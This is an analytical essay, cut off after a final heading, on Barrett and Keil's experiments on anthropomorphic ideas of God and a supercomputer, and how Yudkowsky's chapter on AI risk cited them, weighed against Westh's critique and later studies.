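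They thought it more likely that Uncomp was too new and complicated for most students to use. A student might understand the description well enough to pass a quiz right after reading it, but still be unable to apply it while listening to a story about a woman lost in a forest. Picturing something human-like would then make the story easier to follow. The results for the invented beings fit this explanation well, because students who could keep checking a short description made few errors.

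The third explanation was that students found Uncomp hard to accept because it belongs to the natural world, as a machine with parts in particular places and a particular way of working. Barrett and Keil suggested that students might have been able to follow the stories without making Uncomp human-like if it had been free of such constraints. Students did make few errors about Mog and Beebo, which are free of them. But this doesn't favour the third explanation over the second, since the students who read about these invented beings also had the descriptions in front of them. The third explanation also fits poorly with the result for God. God is not a machine with working parts, and no student who answered the questionnaire said that God is in one place at a time, yet students made more errors about God than about Uncomp.

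### Does the effect extend beyond God?

Barrett and Keil wrote that Uncomp cannot properly substitute for God in this kind of experiment, because Uncomp is part of nature and God is not. They concluded only that human-like ideas play a larger part in stories about God than in stories about Uncomp, and said it was unclear whether the same process caused the errors in both groups.

But at the end of the paper, Barrett and Keil used Uncomp to conclude that people make other agents human-like too when following stories, whether or not they have come across the agent before. This is compatible with their admission that Uncomp is a poor substitute for God. Uncomp would have to be like God in every other relevant way to measure how much of the God result comes from the wording, but not to show that people make human-like errors about something besides God. The broader conclusion is still limited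 by the Uncomp result, because the average was close to guessing and some of the errors need not be human-like. In their abstract, they say only that the tendency may extend to other agents.

They overstated their findings in the general discussion, where they wrote that an overwhelming majority of students used human-like concepts for every character in the experiments, and listed Mog, Beebo and Swek among them. The results for those three are the best evidence in the paper that people can mostly avoid such concepts.

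Barrett and Keil left open whether people model every agent with intentions on a human being, or only agents they understand poorly, because they have no better idea to use. The invented beings are evidence against the first possibility, at least if it means that people can't help doing this, because all three beings act on purpose and students made few errors that treated them as human-like.

The experimenters also considered how the pattern might fit Guthrie's theory, in which people give up a human-like interpretation only when the evidence goes against it. The descriptions of Mog, Beebo and Swek supplied that evidence directly, while God remains mysterious even to people who have just read a list of divine powers. This could explain why the survey about God's powers helped less than the descriptions did. Uncomp is harder to explain this way, because its description also gave plenty of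 evidence that it was nothing like a human, and the students had understood it well enough to pass the quiz. Guthrie's account could cover Uncomp only if people must have the evidence in mind while they follow the story, rather than just knowing it beforehand.

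## How did the 2008 chapter use the experiments to argue about AI?

Barrett and Keil included the computer Uncomp to check whether the wording of their stories had caused the errors about God, and they wrote nothing about forecasting AI. Ten years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky was most interested in the computer. In the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, Yudkowsky (2006) calls it serendipitous that the experimenters had tested a computer, and he uses the result in a section titled "Anthropomorphic bias".

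The experiments take up only one paragraph of that section. The rest of the argument comes from evolutionary theory, science fiction and an imaginary map of all possible minds.

### Why people would picture other minds as human

Yudkowsky first explains why people are so alike. Suppose a complex trait needs ten genes, and half the members of a species carry each gene, independently of the others. Only 1 in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the working trait. He concludes that complex machinery evolves only when each new part builds on parts the species already reliably has, so it ends up the same in every member. For example, all robins have wings, though some may have smoother feathers than others.

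He thinks the same is true of minds. In every known culture, people feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show these emotions with the same facial expressions. People hardly notice what everyone shares, so anthropologists don't treat it as news that a newly discovered tribe eats food and tells stories.

This similarity makes other people easier to predict. Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was another human, so they could predict it by imagining themselves in its place. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that people have little choice but to predict each other this way, because nobody can simulate another person's neurons one by one. People instead use their own brains to imitate the other person's state of mind and see what follows.

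The method should fail when the other mind works differently from a human one, or when there is no mind at all. Yudkowsky's example of the second case is William Paley, the eighteenth-century theologian who concluded from the complex order of living things that someone had designed it, though natural selection can produce that order without any thought.

So far, this explains why people might anthropomorphise, but it doesn't show that they do so unconsciously. Yudkowsky takes the students' errors about God as evidence that people do, often against their deliberate beliefs, and their errors about Uncomp as evidence that they do the same with AI. He calls the bias "insidious" because people can fall into it without intending to, even when they seem to know better.

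### What the magazine alien adds

The recall statements did not cover what God or Uncomp wanted. Yudkowsky discusses motives using the old magazine covers that show an insect-like alien carrying off a woman.

He thinks the artist treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her, without considering the alien's mind. He calls this the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's term for mistaking one's own state of mind for a property of something else. Someone who calls a phenomenon mysterious makes the same mistake if they treat their own ignorance as a feature of the phenomenon. The artist would have found it absurd for an alien to want to mate with a pine tree or a bag of pasta, a comparison made on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

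Pointing out the mistake may not remove it. Yudkowsky imagines asking the illustrator whether a giant male bug wouldn't prefer giant female bugs. The illustrator replies that the alien will soon notice how much softer human skin is, and that an advanced species could genetically engineer itself to like soft skin. But an alien that likes hard exoskeletons has no reason to want that change. The illustrator has moved the human preference from the conclusion to an earlier step in the argument. According to Yudkowsky, people have many chances to do this in a long argument for a human-like conclusion, and the illustrator is only defending an image that came to mind before any of the reasons.

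Someone could reason the same way about AI, granting that an AI need not start out kind but arguing that it would choose to become kind once it was intelligent enough to see the appeal of kindness. This argument assumes the AI already cares about something that makes kindness appealing.

The alien illustrates how someone could assume a motive without noticing, but it is weak evidence that people do this. Yudkowsky writes only that the artist "probably" never asked what a giant bug finds attractive, and the website also presents its account as a guess. An illustrator whose job was to sell magazines may have drawn what would appeal to buyers without having any opinion about the alien's tastes.

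### The map of possible minds

Yudkowsky argues that people who project human motives onto AI are making an unsafe assumption, because there are far too many kinds of possible mind. He asks the reader to picture a map of mind design space, the set of all possible minds. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans, and a slightly larger one around it contains all biological life. The rest of the map contains every other possible mind. The whole map lies within a still larger space of optimisation processes, which includes natural selection, a process that designs complex things without being a mind.

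Living things have similar designs partly because evolution keeps old parts. Many of the genes that control how an embryo's body develops are the same in humans and fruit flies, because changing them would disrupt everything that came to depend on them. Two AI designs need not share this inheritance, and Yudkowsky writes that they might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He concludes that the size of the space of possible designs "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

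Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later statement of the idea, describes "AI" as covering all possible minds outside the small region that human minds occupy, so the answers to most questions about what AIs do may depend on the design. It describes an instinct to think of AIs instead as a strange tribe across the river and to ask about their customs.

The map supports the rule that we can't conclude an AI has some human trait merely because it is intelligent. However, it doesn't show that any particular AI lacks the trait, because that depends on which design its builders arrive at. The philosopher Colin Allen made a related point in his reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of the chapter. Allen agreed that engineering explores only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, but objected that engineers, like evolution, work by modifying inherited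 designs. If so, the AIs that people are likely to build may vary much less than the full range of possible designs.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky doesn't set out his premises in a list, but his argument needs four of them.

1. People attribute human properties to nonhuman agents without noticing, even when they say those agents lack them. His evidence is the experiment on God.
2. They do the same when they think about AI. His evidence is Uncomp.
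3. They project human motives as well as human limits on movement, perception and attention. He relies here on the alien and on Agent Smith, the program in *The Matrix* that shows disgust.
4. The predictions about AI that result are false. He relies here on the width of mind design space.

If all four premises are true, people will make false predictions about what AIs will want while thinking they have allowed for the differences between AIs and humans. The experiments bear directly on only the first two. The map alone can't establish the fourth, because a prediction reached by a bad method can still be correct.

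### How accurately does the chapter describe the experiments?

Oxford University Press published Yudkowsky's chapter in 2008, but several of the free copies online are drafts, including the one Yudkowsky (2007) offers on his own website. The Korean translation on his institute's website has the same date as the English draft, 31 August 2006. The wording discussed below comes from the 2006 draft, and the printed text may differ.

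The draft correctly reports that students made errors that treated Uncomp as human-like, but fewer than students who heard about God. Yudkowsky also quotes accurately from the description of Uncomp's sensors. He calls the anthropomorphism of Uncomp "strong", which overstates the result, since the group's accuracy was close to guessing. He also says that students anthropomorphized Uncomp "significantly" less than God, which the experimenters' tests only narrowly support.

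He is less accurate about which participants did which tasks. He writes that the same people who professed an unlimited God then answered questions about the stories or retold them in their own words. But 13 new participants did the retelling, and Barrett and Keil don't report asking them what they believed about God. The retellings are therefore evidence that people add human limits unprompted, but not that anyone contradicted a stated belief. This error only slightly weakens the first premise, because 18 students completed both the questionnaire and the recall task.

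More importantly, Yudkowsky turns what the students were told into something they believed. He first reports, correctly, that the experimenters told students what Uncomp was like. Two sentences later, he gives the key result as people anthropomorphising an AI even when they "consciously believe" it is unlike a human. The students had learned facts about a fictional machine a few minutes earlier and passed a quiz on them. They may have known those facts only as someone knows the rules of a new board game. A person who has thought about AI for years and decided that it would be nothing like a human holds a different sort of belief, which might protect better against anthropomorphising. The results for God suggest it may not help much, since people who professed an unlimited God still made the errors, but no group in the experiments held a considered view about AI.

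Yudkowsky also calls Uncomp "superintelligent", while Barrett and Keil call it a "super-computer". Uncomp can read minds and act anywhere on earth, so the word has some basis, but nothing in its description suggests that it is better than people at planning, inventing or persuading, the abilities Yudkowsky has in mind when he writes about AI more intelligent than humans. He also leaves out that the students were told the United Nations had built Uncomp to do good and had given it a program for ethics. A student who expected Uncomp to be kind was following the description, so the experiment can't show whether people wrongly assume that an AI will be friendly, which is the mistake that worries Yudkowsky most.

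His summary omits the results that fit his argument least well. He doesn't mention Mog, Beebo and Swek, the invented beings about whom readers made very few human-like errors when they had descriptions in front of them. He also leaves out the experimenters' warnings that Uncomp was not a proper substitute for God and that the errors about the two might have different causes. If he had included these, he would have needed to qualify his claim that people anthropomorphise despite apparent knowledge, to account for how available that knowledge is at the time.

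Much of this comes from Yudkowsky fitting a long paper into one paragraph. Barrett and Keil themselves ended by extending their conclusion from God to other agents, though they also noted that people won't necessarily picture a new character in the same human-like way. Yudkowsky's reading is closer to their boldest statements than to their more careful ones.

### The danger and the remedy

Yudkowsky begins the chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, so he worries about people who are confident that the button does something else. In his example, researchers combine working algorithms without understanding how the whole system operates. They believe the result will be friendly, though they have no detailed idea of what friendliness is or what would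 produce it.

Anthropomorphism could add to this confidence because it lets people make predictions when all they know is that something is "intelligent". But Yudkowsky says only that this may have contributed to AI's history of failed promises. He also gives another cause, comparing some early neural network researchers to alchemists, who expected a sequence of chemicals to produce gold without knowing why it should. Such wishful thinking could lead someone to believe wrongly that an AI would be friendly, even if they never pictured it as human.

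Picturing an AI as human could also make people expect it to be hostile. Agent Smith, for example, is a villain who feels human disgust. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI may well destroy humanity, but on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they reject the prediction that AIs will take revenge for being worked hard without pay, because it assumes AIs have human emotions. So we can't tell from the third premise whether the bias makes people too trusting or too afraid.

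The students' errors resemble another mistake that Yudkowsky describes later in the chapter, underestimating what an intelligent system can do. He writes that when people hear "intelligence", they think of the difference between Einstein and a village idiot, though the difference between humans and other animals is far greater. They then imagine an AI that is brilliant at chess or mathematics but not at persuading people or planning far ahead. Students who remembered God as handling one prayer at a time, or Uncomp as having to move, also underestimated a powerful agent. Yudkowsky doesn't connect the two mistakes. He attributes the one about intelligence to people's habit of noticing how they differ from each other and overlooking what they share.

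Yudkowsky recommends studying evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics, as a remedy for anthropomorphism. Early biologists often tried to predict evolution by asking what they would do in its place. He thinks this produced a lot of nonsense, which biologists began to correct systematically only in the late 1960s. Students can practise on these cases because the right answers are now known. This seems sensible, but he cites no evidence that the practice makes people better at thinking about AI.

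Barrett and Keil's results suggest a more direct remedy. Telling readers that God was radically different from a human didn't help, but keeping a list of an invented being's specific powers in view removed most of the errors. If the same is true of AI, a short description of how a particular system works may do more good than a general warning that AI is alien, though such a description is hard to write for a system nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky's wider answer is to build only what we can understand. Civil engineers can't predict how much weight an arbitrary structure will hold, but they can design a bridge they know will support at least 30 tons.

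### The later life of the citation

A version of the chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Its reference list still includes Barrett and Keil's paper, along with *The Matrix* and Jaynes. In his reply, Allen complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing more recent than 2004 and ignored newer work on how to build well-behaved machines. Allen didn't discuss the experiments, but his complaint also applies to the psychology, because Barrett and Keil's study was 16 years old by then and the list includes no later research on anthropomorphism.

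Other writers on bias and AI risk have drawn on different research. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt cut from a 2018 draft and published later, lists biases that its author considered relevant to AI and well replicated. Anthropomorphism isn't among them, but the author calls the list incomplete, so the omission isn't a judgment on Barrett and Keil's work. Several of the listed biases lead to the same danger without requiring developers to picture the system as human. Developers may come to trust a system simply because they work with it every day (the mere-exposure effect), or assume that disasters happen to other people (optimism bias).

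*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Davies and Roy-Stang, 2025) builds on Yudkowsky's other chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which reviews biases in judging catastrophic risks. One bias it discusses is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind most easily. In the paper's example, someone who has recently watched a film about killer robots is more likely to see AI as dangerous. The same heuristic might also explain why some people imagine AI as human-like, since someone who remembers Agent Smith can recall a human-like AI instead of inventing one.

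On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument without the experiments. They keep the magazine alien and the idea of putting oneself in another's place, and add a real forecast. In 1989, the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, and suggested that machines lacked intuition and imagination. Deep Blue defeated him in a match in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov expected a computer to play like a human without intuition, and never imagined that it might find the same moves in an entirely different way. This is better evidence of a false prediction than a magazine cover, because Kasparov's words are on record and events proved him wrong. But it is a single case, and his mistake was about how well a computer could play, not about what it would want.

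## Do the errors show how people think of God, or how they read stories?

Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the students' errors show how they thought of God. Peter Westh doubts this because he thinks the wording of the stories prompted many of the errors. If he is right, the experiments may show more about how people read stories than about how they think of God.

Westh agrees with Barrett and Keil that people have several ideas of God, some more human-like than others, but disagrees about why students used a human-like one in the story task. Barrett and Keil think people fall back on it because it is easier to use. Westh thinks students weighed the hints they were given and used whichever idea fitted best. If Barrett and Keil are right, the human-like idea should also turn up in tasks without stories, whereas Westh's explanation implies that rewording the stories should remove many of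 the errors.

### The drowning-boy story, phrase by phrase

The essay at Philosophy Talk calls the stories neutral on whether God helps two people at once or one after the other. Barrett and Keil likewise write that God is just as likely to have rescued the boy while still answering the other prayer. The story allows both readings, but the sentence in which God comes to the boy's aid contains several hints favouring the human-like one.

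| Phrase | What it suggests to a listener |
|---|---|
| "Though" | The other prayer might have stopped or delayed God |
| "God was answering another prayer" | God has a task under way that takes time |
| "in another part of the world" | God, or at least God's attention, is far from the river |
| "before long" | God took some time to act, but less than one might expect |
| "God responded by pushing" | God reacts to a request and moves the rock as a body would |

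Westh focuses on the words "though" and "before long". People use "though" to join two facts when the first might have prevented the second. "Though it was raining, she walked to work" makes sense, but "Though it was Tuesday, she walked to work" is puzzling until the listener thinks of a reason Tuesday should matter. Similarly, a listener has to find a reason answering a distant prayer might keep God from helping the boy.

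According to Westh, the sentence makes sense only if God is in one place and takes longer to travel greater distances. That reading is too narrow, because a God who is everywhere but can attend to only one prayer at a time would also explain the "though". But on either reading, the listener has to give God a human limit to understand the sentence.

"Before long" adds a delay. Westh thinks "after a while" or "three minutes later" would be more neutral, but these phrases also leave the listener a delay to explain, and the other prayer is the only explanation given. A student who then agrees that God "had just finished answering another prayer" has drawn the conclusion most writers of such a sentence would expect. Westh thinks students make this error because they are competent users of the language.

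He also objects to verbs such as "answering", "listening" and "enjoying", which imply that God is a being with a mind. Some of his evidence comes from earlier work by Keil himself. Even preschool children, when told that "the Wug is asleep", infer that a Wug could also be hungry, and that it would make no sense to say a Wug lasts two minutes. They work out what kind of thing a Wug is from a single verb, and people might do the same for God when they read "God enjoyed the smell". This objection is weaker than the one about "though", because the verbs don't imply that God's mind is limited. A being could enjoy a smell in Asia and hear every prayer in London at the same time.

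### Hints in the other stories

Westh analyzes only the drowning-boy story, but other stories that Barrett and Keil printed contain similar hints. In the airport story, the jet is so loud that the birds "couldn't even hear each other". The word "even" suggests that if two birds in the same tree can't hear each other, nobody else can hear them either. In the cave story, the lost woman prays for someone to come and help her, and when she wakes, she sees no one. The statement that God "had already left" would explain why she sees no one.

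The clearest case is the story in which God is helping an angel with a crossword puzzle when a woman gets lost in a forest and prays for help. God shows her the way out, and in the last sentence God helps the angel finish the puzzle. The answer key counts it as an error to say that God finished helping the angel after answering the woman's prayer, but listeners normally assume that a storyteller reports events in the order they happened. They would draw the same conclusion about a librarian interrupted by a phone call, so this error reveals very little about anyone's idea of God.

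Another statement about the cave story is "God heard the woman's prayer and helped her." The answer key gives "no" here too, so "yes" counts as an error. In the story, the woman prays aloud and God responds by pushing a stone aside to reveal a tunnel. The key gives "yes" for a very similar statement, that God responded to her prayer by moving a rock. The statement here adds only that God "heard" her, so it is almost certainly a God item, meant to detect the belief that God needs senses. But religious people commonly say that God hears prayers, and they usually mean only that God takes notice of them, so a theologian who denies that God has senses could easily answer "yes".

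Other statements are fairer. In the story of the girl who rescues a bird, God is "aware of" what she did and is pleased by it. A student who remembers that God was pleased by seeing her do it has added sight, which nothing in the wording suggests. Shtulman and Rattner write that participants frequently made this mistake, but Barrett and Keil published no figures for individual statements, so we can't check whether the errors were concentrated on the statements that the stories had prepared listeners to accept.

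### A habit of saying "yes"

The scoring causes a separate problem, because the right answer is "yes" for 21 of the 44 base items but "no" for every God item. Someone who says "yes" when unsure will therefore get about half of such items right among the base items, and none right among the God items.

Adjusted accuracy doesn't correct for this. A student who answered "yes" to everything without listening to the stories would get 48% of the base items and none of the God items right. Their adjusted accuracy would be zero, and they would appear to think of God as extremely human-like. If they answered "no" to everything instead, they would get 52% of the base items and all of the God items right, for an adjusted accuracy of 191%, and would appear to have an extremely abstract idea of God.

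The habit of saying "yes" when unsure might alone explain about 12 points of the 47-point gap between the base items and the God items in the first study. Suppose the students knew some of the answers and said "yes" to the rest. To get 86.2% of the base items right, they would have to be unsure about roughly 26% of them. If they were equally unsure about the God items, they would get about 74% of those right, but they actually got 38.8%.

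Uncertainty could explain more of the gap if students were unsure about more of the God items, which is plausible because many of those items are subtler. It would explain the whole gap only if they were unsure about 61% of the God items. That seems high, but the study can't rule it out.

Every statement about God in Barrett and Keil's experiment suggested a human limit. They could have separated the two explanations by adding statements that make God less human, such as "God helped the boy while still answering the other prayer", for which the correct answer would also be "no". Students who said "yes" to anything plausible would accept both kinds, while students with a human-like idea of God would mostly accept the human-like ones.

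The retellings show that the habit can't be the whole explanation, but not how far it lowered the scores in the other studies.

### Is it hard to think of God as unlimited?

Barrett's 1999 proposal that people use a simpler idea of God when they have to think quickly spread widely among researchers in the psychology of religion. For example, Westh quotes Boyer, who wrote that the recall test puts people under "cognitive pressure" and that tasks requiring fast access bring out the human-like version of God. The philosopher Robert McCauley and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse drew similar conclusions.

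But students also made the errors when they read the stories at their own pace. Barrett wrote that the errors disappeared when the experimenters made the task much easier, but Westh points out that this happened only with the invented beings Mog, Beebo and Swek, not with God.

If hurry doesn't cause the errors, stories would have to be harder to think about than questions of doctrine. Westh finds this implausible because four-year-olds tell stories without any schooling, whereas abstract discussion develops late and depends on learning. He admits the argument is crude, and it doesn't quite address what Barrett and Keil had in mind. Four-year-olds' stories are mostly about characters who are in one place at a time. A story about someone who is everywhere may be hard to follow even for an adult with plenty of time. So the experiments leave open whether people find it hard to keep an unlimited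 being in mind.

Westh's explanation is that students respond to conflicting hints. The wording of the stories suggests a human-like character, while anything the experimenters say beforehand about the character's powers suggests a nonhuman one. He supports this by comparing the students who heard about Uncomp with those who answered questions about God first. Both groups had been led to think about nonhuman powers before listening to the stories at normal speed. By his calculation, adjusted accuracy was 60.2% for the Uncomp group and 54.9% for the other. (Barrett and Keil give 59.9% for Uncomp because they averaged the students' individual scores, while Westh divided one group average by the other.) He takes the similarity as a sign that the same process was at work in both groups.

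This is possible, but two similar scores are weak evidence of a common cause. Each group had 15 students, and their scores varied so much that the true difference could easily be 15 points or more in favour of Uncomp. The groups could also have made their errors for different reasons. For example, one group may have lost track of a complicated machine, and the other may have openly believed in a human-like God.

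Westh's explanation accounts for the order of many of the results. Scores were lowest when students heard about God with no preparation, higher after questions or a spoken description, and highest when a printed description remained in view. But it doesn't easily explain why the instruction to think of God as radically different from a human didn't help, since that is a very direct hint.

Westh also gives examples of gods who are described differently depending on the kind of text or occasion. In the myths of the Maasai of Kenya and Tanzania, the god EnkAi once lived among people, but hymns identify him with the sky, the earth and other parts of nature. In Babylonian and Assyrian rituals, the god Girra was literally fire, while in narratives he was completely human-like. Singing a hymn isn't obviously slower or more reflective than telling a myth, so these differences may have little to do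 with mental effort. They suggest that storytelling encourages a human-like god, perhaps because stories need characters who go places and do things in order. However, a scholar chose these examples, and nobody measured what the worshippers had in mind.

### Barrett and Keil's replies

Barrett and Keil knew that their stories might suggest a human-like God, and they offered three pieces of evidence that this couldn't explain the errors.

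One argument against blaming the stories alone is that thinking about God beforehand reduced the errors, which it shouldn't have done if the stories alone determined the answers. Westh calls this a straw man, because nobody would claim that the reader's own ideas have no influence. The more plausible claim is that the stories push readers strongly towards a human-like character, which would explain why students still did so badly after thinking about God. He is right, because an improvement of less than nine points doesn't show that students' ideas of God caused most of the errors.

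Barrett and Keil's strongest evidence is the low number of errors about Mog, Beebo and Swek, though the printed descriptions helped those readers. They had tried to allow for this by having some students take the survey about God's powers, which used the same wording as the descriptions. Those students still made more errors than the ones who read about the invented beings, and Barrett and Keil took this as strong evidence that students were applying their own human-like ideas of God.

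Westh thinks the difference might instead come from the form of the preparation. Readers learn what a character is like from a description, while a questionnaire only collects their own views, so it should be a weaker hint. Westh may understate the questionnaire's effect, because the students mostly agreed with the statements and could refer back to their ratings. But their page also included some statements they would probably reject, and it had no instruction to keep God's unusual properties in mind. A fairer comparison would use a printed description of God that matched Mog's word for word. If readers still made more errors about God than about Mog, the likely cause would be the ideas of God they already had.

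The retellings, the third piece of evidence, don't counter Westh's argument, because the people who wrote them had read the same wording. Someone who wrote that God couldn't hear the birds may have been following the hint in "couldn't even hear each other". Westh even uses the comparison with Santa Claus to support his own case, because its writer said the story "suggests" that God is limited.

But some additions are hard to trace to the wording. In one story, God looks at a colourful rock on a dirt road in Australia until a herd of cattle tramples past. One participant wrote that God "looked down from heaven", and another also described God looking down. The original doesn't place God above the road, so these participants must have taken the detail from ideas or phrases about God that they already knew. They may have used "looked down from heaven" as a figure of speech, as many believers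 do.

On balance, Westh shows that the stories are not neutral, and that the size of the errors is a poor guide to how human-like people's ideas of God are. He does not show or claim that the stories created the idea of a human-like God. In his account, readers must still have that idea available to choose it.

### The test Westh proposed

Westh describes an experiment that could settle much of this. It would compare the original stories with versions that tell the same events without the suggestive wording. If he is right, people should make far fewer errors about the reworded stories. He expects some errors to remain, because other features of storytelling probably also lead readers to imagine a human-like God. If Barrett and Keil are right, the rewording should make little difference.

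He suggested basing the test on a 1998 study by Barrett. Barrett had used the method in northern India, where Hindu participants answered questionnaires about Brahman, Shiva, Vishnu or Krishna and also did a story task. They described the gods very differently in the two tasks, much as the American students had. Westh notes that these participants also worked at their own pace and could keep the printed stories in front of them.

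The study in India makes it less likely that the original result was specific to American students or to one religious tradition. But it doesn't resolve Westh's objection, because it used the same kind of stories. If the wording misled readers in New York State, it could have misled readers in India too.

Westh proposed the experiment in a footnote but did not run it. Psychologists who later studied human-like ideas of God left out the stories. Andrew Shtulman and his co-authors asked people which human properties God has, and Michael Barlev and his colleagues timed people as they judged statements about God. Both approaches can show whether a human-like idea of God appears when no story suggests it, but they can't confirm the percentages from 1996 because they don't repeat the recall task.

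### What people say about God without a story

In the first of three studies in *Attributes of God*, Shtulman and Lindeman (2016) found that people attributed significantly more psychological properties to God than physiological ones. People who attributed more of these human properties also tended to be more religious.

Shtulman and Rattner used a similar task with 275 undergraduates, 58% of whom believed in God. They asked whether God has each of twelve human properties: four psychological (such as thinking and dreaming), four biological (such as eating and sneezing), and four physical (such as sitting and getting wet). On average, participants attributed 2.4 psychological properties to God, compared with 0.6 biological and 0.9 physical ones. The difference between psychological and biological properties is very large, about 1.4 standard deviations judging by the published test statistic.

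These results support part of Barrett and Keil's claim, since people say that God sees, talks or thinks even without a story to prompt them. But the participants said these things openly, so the results don't support the idea of a hidden concept. The results also complicate the contrast between the abstract God people say they believe in and the human-like God of their everyday thinking. Many people say they believe in a God with a mind something like ours, and they mostly reject only the idea that God has a body.

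Participants in Shtulman and Rattner's study attributed an average of 3.9 of the twelve properties, with a standard deviation of 3.1 and a range from none to all twelve. Believers attributed more than atheists (4.6 compared with 2.8), but about half of the atheists attributed at least three. Shtulman and Rattner see similar variation in the 1996 experiments, where they say accuracy ranged from 27% to 91%. Those figures match the lowest and highest scores of the three students whom Barrett and Keil quoted as examples, all from the group that thought about God first, so the full range may have been wider.

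Such differences are too strongly and consistently linked to other beliefs to mean just that some people took a questionnaire more seriously than others. Shtulman (2010) raised that possibility in an earlier study of 32 believers. Of the half who attributed more human properties to God, 94% also said that God has a physical appearance, compared with 19% of the other half. In the larger study, the number of properties people attributed to God correlated at .47 with how concretely they answered questions about matters such as Heaven, angels and prayer.

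Shtulman and Rattner think one of their findings counts against theological correctness. People who gave God more human properties were slightly more likely to have learned their beliefs from a religious authority (a correlation of .12) and to say that their beliefs had grown stronger over time (.21). If religious teaching replaced a human-like God with an abstract one, we might expect the opposite. But both correlations are small, and Barrett's claim was about how one person's answers change between tasks, which this questionnaire didn't measure. The finding does cast doubt on the assumption that religious teaching is always abstract, and official doctrine does include human-like descriptions of God, such as "heavenly father."

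Barrett and Keil did not report how many students denied that God has a particular human limit and then applied that limit to God, so the averages in their 1996 study may hide large differences between them.

### Judging single sentences about God

The best evidence against a purely story-based explanation comes from *The Embodied God* (Barlev, Mermelstein and colleagues, 2019). Christians judged whether statements about God were true or false according to Christian doctrine, as quickly and accurately as possible. Some statements have the same answer for God as for an ordinary person, while others have opposite answers. If people use what they know about persons when they think about God, they should be slower and less accurate on the statements with opposite answers.

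The researchers wrote the statements in sets of four.

| Statement | True of an ordinary person? | True of God, by doctrine? |
|---|---|---|
| "God is able to be at my church and at other churches" | Yes | Yes |
| "God is never at my church nor is He at other churches" | No | No |
| "God is at my church when He is not at other churches" | Yes | No |
| "God is at all times at my church and at other churches" | No | Yes |

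This design avoids two weaknesses of the story task, since it has no "though" or "before long" and no plot to keep track of. A habit of saying "yes" doesn't matter much either. Each pair has one statement that is true by doctrine and one that is false, so the habit would lower accuracy about equally for both pairs.

In the first experiment, 127 Christians recruited online were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements, both those about God's body and location and those about God's mind, such as whether God can have false beliefs. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy was 0.25 to 0.61 standard deviations for the physical statements and 0.55 to 0.94 for the psychological ones. The conflict slowed people more than twice as much on the physical statements as on the psychological ones.

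When people have time to answer, they readily deny that God has a body, but that last result, compared with Shtulman's, suggests that they find the denial harder to apply than the questionnaires indicate. This evidence supports the central idea behind theological correctness and doesn't depend on stories.

Barlev and colleagues published their plan in advance, then repeated the accuracy test with 19 students in Hawaii, slightly fewer than the 22 they had planned. The students got 90.0% of the conflicting physical statements right, compared with 94.9% of the others (an effect of 0.57 standard deviations). For psychological statements, the figures were 87.9% and 96.5% (0.81 standard deviations). These results closely resembled those of the first experiment.

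In a third experiment, 219 people each judged statements about either God, Jesus or the Holy Spirit. Christian doctrine holds that Jesus had a human body, and earlier research had found that believers think of the Holy Spirit as the least person-like of the three. All three groups showed the effect, and the researchers found no sign that its size differed between them. So people seem to draw on their knowledge of persons even when they think about a being they rarely picture in human form.

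The conflicting statements might just have been awkwardly worded. To check, the researchers gave 69 churchgoers many of the same statements with "my priest" in place of "God". The disadvantage disappeared, and accuracy on the physical statements shifted slightly the other way. The story experiments needed this kind of control, which changes the character but keeps the sentence. It works well for the physical statements and for accuracy on the psychological ones. It doesn't test response times on the psychological statements, because the ones that the researchers could adapt for a priest had not slowed people down when they were about God either.

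These experiments have limits. The participants were all Christians, mostly white Americans in the online studies, and the researchers excluded anyone whose answers were no better than guessing, in case they didn't hold mainstream beliefs. That is reasonable in a study of people who know the doctrine, but it leaves out people whose idea of God differs most from it. Reaction times also can't show exactly what someone pictures. A person may hesitate over the statement about whether God can occupy the space inside a boulder because it seems a strange thing to ask.

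The effect is also much smaller than the one in the stories. The students in Hawaii were five to nine percentage points less accurate when doctrine conflicted with everyday knowledge of people, and still answered about nine in ten of those statements correctly. In the first story experiment, the gap between base items and God items was 47 points. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because Barlev and colleagues told people to answer by doctrine and Barrett and Keil did not. But we would expect this difference if people have a human-like idea of God that interferes with the one they profess, and the stories made its effect look much larger. Westh's objection and Barrett and Keil's main conclusion can therefore both be largely right.

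### Human-like or only agent-like?

Some researchers question whether "human-like" is the right description of the errors. Westh mentions a debate in which Barrett himself suggested that people understand gods through mental systems for dealing with agents of any kind. On this view, people treat God as an agent rather than modelling God on a human being, though humans are the agents they know best.

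Barrett and Keil's recall statements can't distinguish between these possibilities. Being in one place, needing senses and attending to one thing at a time are limits that humans share with other animals. A dog at the airport couldn't hear the birds over the jet either. Many of the errors therefore show only that students treated God as an agent with ordinary limits, so "agent-like" is the safer description.

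Barlev and colleagues describe a "person" concept, but much of what they include in it applies equally to objects or agents in general. According to the research they cite, babies expect objects to follow continuous paths and agents to pursue goals. The statements about false beliefs come closer to something distinctively human, but they concern what God knows, not what God feels or wants.

People mention the more specifically human properties when researchers simply ask them about God. One participant in Shtulman and Rattner's study wrote that God "loves, gets angry, judges", and 56% of participants described a God who intervenes in human affairs. These people may well think of God as human-like in the full sense, but they were stating their beliefs, not revealing an idea they would have denied.

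## What must be added to get from these experiments to a mistake about AI?

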